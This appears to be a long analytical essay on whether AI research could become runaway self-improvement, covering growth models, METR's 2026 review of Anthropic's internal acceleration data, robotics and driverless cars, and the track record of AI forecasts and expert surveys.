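METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared rates of progress across fields. It estimated time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time, on nine benchmarks. Most tested work on a screen, such as mathematics, programming and using websites, but one was a robotics simulation and another was Tesla's driver-assistance system. The horizons differed more than a hundredfold between fields. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about four months. Tesla's system improved slowly.

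A field whose horizon is a hundredth of the leader's would need 6.6 doublings to reach the leader's current level. That would take a little over two years if its horizon doubled every four months, but more than nine years if it doubled every 17 months. The four-month median is a poor guide to robots because so few of the nine benchmarks involved movement, and the robot arm was simulated. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

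Some of the variation in time horizons has nothing to do with bodies. Epoch AI cites a set of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes each. The best systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of them, although they could retrieve information from texts that would take a person days to read. A short time horizon is therefore not enough to show that a task requires a body.

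### Driverless cars

Hubert Dreyfus illustrated know-how with an experienced driver slowing down for a bend. Driverless cars now do this in several American cities.

Self-driving cars also seem to drive safely. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Google's sister company, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of the data because the company must report its crashes to the government. The distance is too short to compare deaths alone, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death. The data also end in January 2025, before Waymo offered the public much motorway driving.

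Deployment has been slower and less complete. By Brooks's count, Waymo operated in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Its cars also depend on people. When the software can't handle a situation, remote staff tell the car what to do, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to close doors that passengers leave open.

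The dependence of Waymo's self-driving cars on human help became obvious in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars treated more than 7,000 dark signals as four-way stops, as the law requires, but some asked a human to confirm first. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo then changed the software so that its cars would act more decisively in such conditions.

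Self-driving cars are evidence against the embodiment argument, because they steer, brake and yield in traffic for millions of miles without needs or a living body. Remote staff supply judgement in unusual situations, which supports the weaker claim that such judgement is harder to learn than ordinary driving. But self-driving cars also show the risk of forecasting from demonstrations. Holson pointed out to Scientific American that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009 and that he could not buy a ride until 2024. Most of those years went into making the cars reliable.

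### Whether a singularity needs robots

AI research is largely programming, so a machine could do much of it without being able to pick up a glass. Slow progress in robotics therefore does not refute the claim that AI progress could become runaway. It does count against versions of the singularity like Kurzweil's, in which human life as a whole is transformed, because houses, power stations and hospitals would have to change.

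The most likely alternative is runaway progress in software followed by slower physical change. The software progress would start on existing chips, and would stall if better software needed many more chips than people could build. But physical change might not have to wait for robots, since billions of people can already do manual work. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, suggests that AI systems could first raise output by directing human workers, and that factories run entirely by robots could come later. Better software would also improve the robots. Robots with ordinary pincers completed Holson's tasks once they had a better model, which suggests that software had limited them more than their hands had.

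Physical growth would still take time. Brooks argues that research, hype and large-scale deployment proceed at very different speeds, and that people mistakenly assume they are the same. His example of unusually fast deployment is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew by about 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 21 years. Robots that built more robots might multiply faster than rockets, but they would first have to work reliably in factories they had never seen.

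## Evidence from inside AI companies on whether AI speeds up its own improvement

AI companies would be the first to see runaway progress in software, because their researchers work with new models months before the public does. Several companies have published figures on how much AI contributes to its own development, and in the autumn of 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Whether such figures support the claim of runaway progress depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, since AI could do all of the research and keep getting better at it without progress ever running away.

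### How much each doubling must help the next

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the model behind most recent work on this question. It comes from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{a} A^{1-b}$$

*A* is the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research they can do with a given amount of computation, and the left-hand side is how fast *A* rises. *R* is the research input and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *a* is the gain from more research input. Economists usually take it to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

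Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δR*ᵃ/*A*ᵇ. If people do all the research and their number stays the same, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2ᵇ, so progress slows. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the last.

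If the first doubling takes 12 months and *a* is 1, the outcome depends entirely on *b*:

| *b* | Returns to research (*a*/*b*) | Length of successive doublings, in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | Infinitely many doublings within 41 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 … | Ever slower growth |

The 41 months is the sum of the whole series, 12/(1 − 0.707). Returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles once, and the runaway claim holds only if they are above one. In the bottom row, AI does all the research and never stops improving, but the tenth doubling alone takes 512 years.

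The value of *a* matters just as much. If AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, doubling their number produces far less than double the progress. With *a* at 0.5, the case in the top row would produce only steady growth.

*A* measures efficiency, so the model describes a growing number of equally clever researchers. Ord calls this a labour explosion and considers it roughly a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

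### Ord's theorem

The model assumes that progress is continuous, with each improvement helping the research as soon as someone thinks of it. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and he proves that it determines whether growth reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense, rising past every finite level before some finite date.

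His theorem shows that growth reaches a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total over infinitely many generations and capability eventually passes every limit. Large gains per generation cannot make up for generation times that add up to an infinite total. If every generation takes at least a week, only finitely many fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date.

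Chalmers's speed explosion meets the first condition because its ever-shorter doublings take only four years in total. Generations lasting 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on would not meet it, because their total grows without limit, though very slowly.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements to the software around a model take seconds to try, but a better way of pretraining takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Even without a singularity, growth could still be extremely fast. If each new model in the top row of the table doubles efficiency and takes at least a month to make, the first eight doublings take 38 months and each later one takes a month. Efficiency then rises about 4,000-fold a year until it reaches some other limit.

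The theorem shows that returns above one lead to a singularity only if generations can keep getting shorter. This corrects the mathematics but offers little comfort, because a 4,000-fold improvement every year would be hardly any different from a singularity for the society that had to deal with it. Ord points out that even Kurzweil preferred a formula that never reaches infinity.

Ord also concludes that growth measured over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion unless we already know what form the growth takes, because both conditions concern everything that happens later. Measured returns above one would be evidence for a runaway, but the returns could fall the following year.

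### Thorstad's case that the growth assumptions are unsupported

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that Good, Chalmers and others gave far too little evidence for such a strong claim about growth. He also gave reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas get harder to find, a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, chips have physical limits, and huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in many fields, including chess.

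The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of research, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period, so each doubling of research produced around five doublings of density. If chips had been doing the research, the simple model would have predicted an explosion. Five overstates the return to research, because chip companies also spent more and more on factories, but the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find while returns stay above one. For the American economy as a whole, the same study's estimates imply returns of only about a third.

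The chess example is also weaker than it looks. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning, so a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds tenfold. A program whose rating rises by the same amount every year is improving linearly in rating but exponentially in odds, and both are natural scales.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated the returns for AI software at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. At 1.2, with the same first doubling and *a* still at 1, the whole infinite series takes about nine years. At 0.4, there is no explosion. Thorstad is right that nobody has established the assumption the runaway claim depends on. But his evidence doesn't establish that the assumption is false, and the best direct estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion.

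### Twelve times as productive

In a survey of 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. By October, employees answering informal polls on Slack estimated that the best internal model had about a twelvefold effect. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

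People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks they did with AI took 19% longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data in which later models seem to speed programmers up, but the method has become unreliable, partly because many programmers now avoid doing tasks without AI. METR has also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's *Featured Research* adds that there are reasons to doubt the real gain is even that large.

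Records of finished work are harder to exaggerate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Decoder, the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

Thomas Kwa (2026), who led METR's work on time horizons, argued that the figure is still informative. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied several standard economic models of how workers divide their time. Under all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher achieves. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The obvious weakness is the assumption about the value of a line, because an AI that writes 30 lines where a person would write 10 triples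 the count without achieving anything more.

Even if individuals are several times more productive, the company as a whole would speed up by much less, because their work is only one of the things it depends on. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* compares research to a pipe with several narrow points. Making the narrowest point four times as wide increases the flow only up to the limit set by the second narrowest. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Mythos, estimated that engineers were working 1.6 times as fast, but that AI progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. Research also needs chips for experiments and people who don't write code, and some progress comes from larger training runs rather than better methods.

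These estimates let us convert the poll results into rates of overall progress. If better methods account for 70% of all progress, a 1.6-fold gain in engineering speed must have sped up the discovery of methods by about 25%. If each further multiplication of engineering speed has a similar effect, a fourfold gain makes overall progress about 1.65 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain about 2.6 times. So even if the employees who answered "twelve" were right, we should expect a company to improve its models only two or three times as fast as before.

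### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam wrote in September 2026 that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress and thinks AI will at some point improve itself without help. But he doubts this will lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he expects diminishing returns to persist even when machines do all the work.

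His main evidence is that AI systems complete little research alone. Even on tasks that take a person under 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. A project of ten such tasks, with no chance to recover from a failure, would succeed about 22% of the time. A model can often notice a mistake and try again, so that figure is too pessimistic, but real projects also have far more than ten steps. At Anthropic, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks, yet the company's graph shows none that it completed autonomously.

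Naam's evidence is better for ruling out fully automatic research in 2026 than for measuring how much AI speeds up its own improvement. An assistant that needs constant supervision can still double what its supervisor gets done, and the growth model doesn't depend on who does which part of the work. Others use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from such assistance to a machine that designs its successor alone, so the economist Tom Cunningham wrote a guide to its meanings, which Naam recommends.

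### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far came out on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's records of training compute, the efficiency of its methods and the test results of unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the findings at length.

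METR found that Anthropic's best score on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering evidence it could not publish, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

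This was more than many specialists had expected. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how far AI can automate AI research, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

The most ordinary explanation for the acceleration would have been faster growth in training compute. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had raised this possibility a few months earlier, when the main sign of acceleration was a single model whose score might have come from an unusually large training run. METR was confident that this was not the cause, because Anthropic's training compute had not been growing faster than before. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the share at about 80% and says METR considered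 this number very uncertain.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. This can be roughly compared with Naam's estimate by defining the strength of the loop as how much further progress each unit of progress causes, so that the loop sustains itself at a strength of one. A loop with a strength of one fifth would speed up progress by 25%, because 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 and so on adds up to 1.25. A speed-up of 1.72 requires a strength of about 0.42, so the loop would have to become about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself, rather than the five to ten times that Naam estimated. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, the factor is about five, which matches the low end of Naam's estimate. METR's report therefore suggests that Naam underestimated the loop's strength, but doesn't refute his estimate.

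### How far to trust the doubling

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing parts include the analysis of what might slow progress down. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

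Readers therefore depend on METR's judgement and independence. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was about to go public, and investors may like to hear that its progress has doubled. But METR has been willing to contradict the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Scripps News also reports that METR's staff disagreed among themselves about the new evidence, which is some reassurance that they did not simply adopt the company's view.

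A sceptic can raise further objections to the measurement. Anthropic built the index and supplied the scores of the unreleased models, which affect the result. Its documentation for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its later documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included newer models. The three figures are mostly successive attempts to measure one change in slope with more data, so they are weak evidence that the speed-up is itself growing.

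The index also consists of tasks whose answers a program can check, and models tend to improve fastest on such tasks. METR therefore restricted its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". The ratio also depends on its baseline, and METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the apparent acceleration is only a return to normal.

Causes other than AI assistance also contributed to the change, and METR thought they had probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* suggests one possible cause. It found that progress had sped up on three of the four public measures it examined, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which improve two to three times as fast as other models. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes much of that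 gain, but developers kept expanding reinforcement learning afterwards.

METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. I trust the finding that Anthropic has sped up, since even the bottom of the interval is well above one, but I am much less confident in the size of the speed-up and the 80% figure.

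### Why a doubling is not yet a runaway

Even if we measured the speed-up exactly, we would still not know the returns to research. Suppose AI assistance doubles a company's research input within a year, on top of the growth that had kept progress steady until then. If *a* is 1, progress immediately becomes twice as fast. If the input then goes back to growing at its old rate, ideas get harder to find sooner than they otherwise would have, and progress slowly returns to its old pace for any *b* above zero. The company ends up permanently ahead of where it would have been, but there is no explosion.

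The model's condition for a runaway, that *a* is greater than *b*, applies once AI does essentially all the research. While companies are still handing work over from people to machines, progress can speed up even if returns are below one, because the handover adds research input. Ord describes this as a phase in which progress climbs from the pace of human research to the pace of machine research and then settles there. METR's doubling is what one would expect near the beginning of either this phase or a runaway.

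The difference between a handover and a runaway would show up later. After a handover, the speed-up should level off when little human work is left to replace. In a runaway, it should keep growing even with a fixed stock of chips, and the time between generations of models should shrink. Ord suggests requiring companies to report this time, which would let outsiders check for this change.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in methods, chips or data that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Employees told METR that most of the gain came from AI helping people, though there were signs that models working alone would soon contribute more. Ajeya Cotra, who built the forecast from biological anchors and now works at METR, was less guarded. According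 to thezvi, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold set in its own safety policy.

That threshold concerns danger, and a company can pass it while still far from runaway self-improvement. If progress doubles in speed, the company has half as much time to find out what a new model can do before the next one arrives.

### Is AI research more like mathematics or more like management?

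The economist Robin Hanson objects that gains in mathematics and code may not carry over to other work. He has held since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that ability consists of many separate pieces of know-how, and that getting better at one does little for the rest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research itself resembles mathematics, which would put it among the fields in which machines improve fastest.

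They could both be right. A runaway in AI research requires AI systems to be good at AI research, not at nursing or negotiation, so Hanson's objection applies mainly to how much would follow from a runaway. The disagreement that matters for the runaway claim is over how much of AI research can be checked as easily as a proof.

Some AI research is easy to check. A researcher trying to train a model with less computation can run the old and new methods and compare the losses. Checking whether a program runs faster on a given chip is even easier, and more efficient use of chips is the kind of gain that the growth model describes.

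But unlike a proof, which is either valid or not, a result from a small experiment may not hold in a large one, as happens with some reinforcement learning methods. Testing it at scale can take weeks on thousands of chips, however fast the AI researchers think. This is the bottleneck in the environment that Chollet describes, and it keeps *a* low. The researchers also have to decide which of many plausible ideas to test at scale, and no program can check the same day whether they chose well.

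In METR's experience, models have designed useless tests, which suggests that they are still weak at such decisions. OpenAI nevertheless says it is making strong progress towards a model that could advance deep learning and alignment research by March 2028, The Indian Express reports.

Benjamin Todd gets an earlier date by extending Anthropic's internal data. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This extrapolates from the claimed trend, and even if it came true on time, we would still not know the returns to research.

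A partial runaway is also possible, in which AI systems become vastly more efficient at the checkable part of AI research but no better at choosing questions. They would then get more out of every chip each month, while people decided what to use the chips for. Ord similarly writes that even with unlimited effective computation, today's designs and training methods might not succeed in fields that have no clean way to rate an answer's quality. In a partial runaway, Hanson would be right about most of the economy, even as progress on the capabilities index became extremely fast.

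## Forecasts and surveys: which side has predicted better

We can't yet judge forecasts of runaway progress, but people have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. If "too speculative" means that such forecasts are unreliable, we can check that against their record.

Early forecasts of AI progress were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do.

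Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined an earlier mistake. In the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, the four organisers, including Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky, predicted that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language, abstraction or machines that improve themselves. The organisers knew what computers could do and had divided the problem into sensible parts, so an impartial reader in 1955 would have had good reason to trust them. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly trained people could do, and nothing at the time suggested that understanding an English sentence would prove far harder.

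Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in computing, did much better. In his 1965 report *Alchemy and AI*, he predicted that the field's early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, and he correctly included ambiguous language and the importance of context among them. Armstrong and colleagues call this astoundingly prescient. But Dreyfus also suggested that computers might be close to the limit of their abilities, and that nobody could do anything directly towards building an intelligent machine. He had also scorned chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. He identified the difficulties correctly but wrongly inferred that researchers would not find a way around them.

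People may remember these famous cases because they were extreme, but a broader collection of predictions looks no better. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute found 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, that gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates were about as widely scattered as everyone else's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Over a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. This strongly supports the charge of speculation. But these forecasters had no measured trend in what AI systems could do, so they relied on computer hardware or their own sense of how hard the problem was.

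### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, and Armstrong and colleagues split that description into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed them, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. They judged a statement true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments and false or weakly false in 46%, and could not classify the rest. In reviews that Kurzweil did or commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

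The researchers considered 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. That is hard to confirm without knowing how a well-informed person with no theory of accelerating returns would have scored in 1999. They also concluded that Kurzweil's trends in computing deserve more trust than his judgement, since he rated his own accuracy at around 90% and so was not learning much from his mistakes. His accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. When Armstrong organised a similar exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, the volunteers rated more than half of them as plainly false.

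### Does extrapolation work for other technologies?

A study of technology trends in general gives reason to expect this. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible starting year, they ignored later costs and projected the average change over the previous five years up to 20 years ahead. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to compare with the real costs.

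They assumed that each year's cost changes by a steady percentage plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. The expected size of the error is then

$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

Here *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. *Ξ* is the average squared error in the logarithm of the cost, relative to how much that technology's cost usually varies from year to year. The *τ* inside the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks. The *τ*²/*m* comes from estimating the slope with limited data and is the larger term at long range.

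The actual errors were larger for forecasts further ahead, much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large overall as predicted, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model for this and could then state how uncertain a forecast was. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, they gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013.

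We can use the formula to estimate how quickly a forecast of AI progress might become useless. Suppose METR's time horizons, which go back about seven years, behave like these costs, and a one-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of two. A three-year forecast would then typically be wrong by a factor of about four, and a ten-year forecast by a factor of about 24.

The real uncertainty for AI may well be greater. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest also varied most from year to year, and AI abilities have improved faster than almost anything in their sample. When they forecast more than about 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, though they had much less data for forecasts that long.

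A sceptic can fairly object to the choice of the 53 technologies. One of the 13 excluded was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and whose costs experts had underestimated for decades by a factor of about three. A forecaster at the start of the nuclear industry would not have known to exclude it. The study therefore shows how well trends continue among technologies that turned out to improve, and a new technology might not be one of them. By 2026 this objection has little force against AI, which has clearly been improving.

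Knowing how many units of a product have been made improves cost forecasts less than one might hope. Wright's law predicts a product's cost from the total number ever made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared it with extrapolating the cost trend over time and found that when one method is badly wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

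### Underestimating mathematics

Once researchers had good benchmarks for language models, they could score forecasts within a year or two. Many of those forecasts were too cautious. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50%, close to what they had expected for 2025. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who now studies AI timelines, wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects (recorded in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*).

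The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Experts on AI gave an 8.6% probability that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

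These results are evidence against cautious judgement, but weaker evidence for extrapolation. Steinhardt's forecasters had hardly any trend to extend, because MATH had been public for only a few months when they made their predictions. Trend lines have also underestimated progress at times, as METR's original doubling time did.

Mathematics may have produced a much bigger surprise since then. Armstrong and colleagues distinguished goals that people can reach by steady work from goals that need a new idea, and thought it very hard to predict when the second kind would be reached. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved it. He added that Anthropic had since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines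 to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The claim deserves caution until other mathematicians have confirmed that the Lean version states the right theorem.

If the proof holds, it came sooner than most specialists expected. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of more than 300 experts. Their median estimate was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions that include the Riemann hypothesis. No trend line gave the right year either, and we can't infer from a mathematical proof when machines will have the ideas that AI research needs.

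### A scenario that was too fast, then too slow

Other forecasters have expected too much. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superhuman systems soon follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the work, wrote a similar story in 2021 about the years to 2026. He correctly anticipated models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. He also expected AI to reach expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

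*AI 2027* describes events that its team thought were more likely to happen in 2027 than in any other single year, but more likely still to happen sometime after 2027. Many readers took it as a prediction that everything would happen in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was already 2028 at publication, and the team kept the story in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

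The scenario's authors later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Naam's assessment is much harsher. He calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. But the scenario used METR's scale, and its authors had warned that real work might be very different, so part of that factor comes from the difference between benchmarks and real work rather than an error about the rate of progress.

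AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has also published how its members' views changed. The table gives the year by which each thought general AI more likely than not:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | none recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 2035 |

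Both men moved their dates earlier by decades and then, during 2025, later by several years. Some of this is what honest forecasters should do when the evidence changes. In July 2025, for instance, Lifland moved his date later partly because he had corrected his model. Within months, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company with such a coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

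Neither side has predicted better on every question. Since 2021, people who expected slow progress on benchmarks have usually been wrong. Optimists have the worse record on human-level AI, and on robots and driverless cars, where even Rodney Brooks now thinks his dates were too early. A record on one kind of forecast is the wrong evidence for judging another, as when sceptics cite Simon against a one-year forecast of coding scores or enthusiasts cite MATH in support of a date for the singularity.

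### What surveys of experts measure

Survey forecasts of when machines will outperform people depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks. The forecast for tasks also changed quickly, since it was 2060 in the previous year's survey.

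In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published the survey that sceptics cite most often. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence. The question had no date, and "current approaches" can mean anything from training on more text to the whole of deep learning. Someone who expected general AI in 2030 after one more new idea could have answered "very unlikely". The survey is therefore evidence that specialists doubted scaling was enough, but weak evidence of how soon they expected general AI.

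The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition when it surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, asking about AI that surpasses a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

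Earlier research into expert judgement gives a general reason to put little weight on such opinions. Armstrong and colleagues draw on it to explain that experts predict well when they repeat the same kind of task and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the arrival of general AI gets no such feedback, because that happens at most once. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that understanding today's systems in detail doesn't tell a researcher what a hypothetical future one will be like. Researchers are much better placed to predict next year's models, and a forecast that breaks the problem into measurable parts is better than a bare date.

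### The revisions of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led several prominent forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They count this milestone as reached roughly when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human team without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

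This was a big change from August, when Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 and Lifland's median was around 2030. thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one METR found only about a 4% chance. By METR's figures, AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast at the start of the year.

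Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, went further, saying there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes expecting an overthrow that soon as an outlying view even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

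thezvi thinks the revisions are in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that forecasters should have moved months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration in public. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had looked at one such company forecast and given it about a 6% chance of coming true. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted it to be more precise and to include intermediate steps that people could check sooner.

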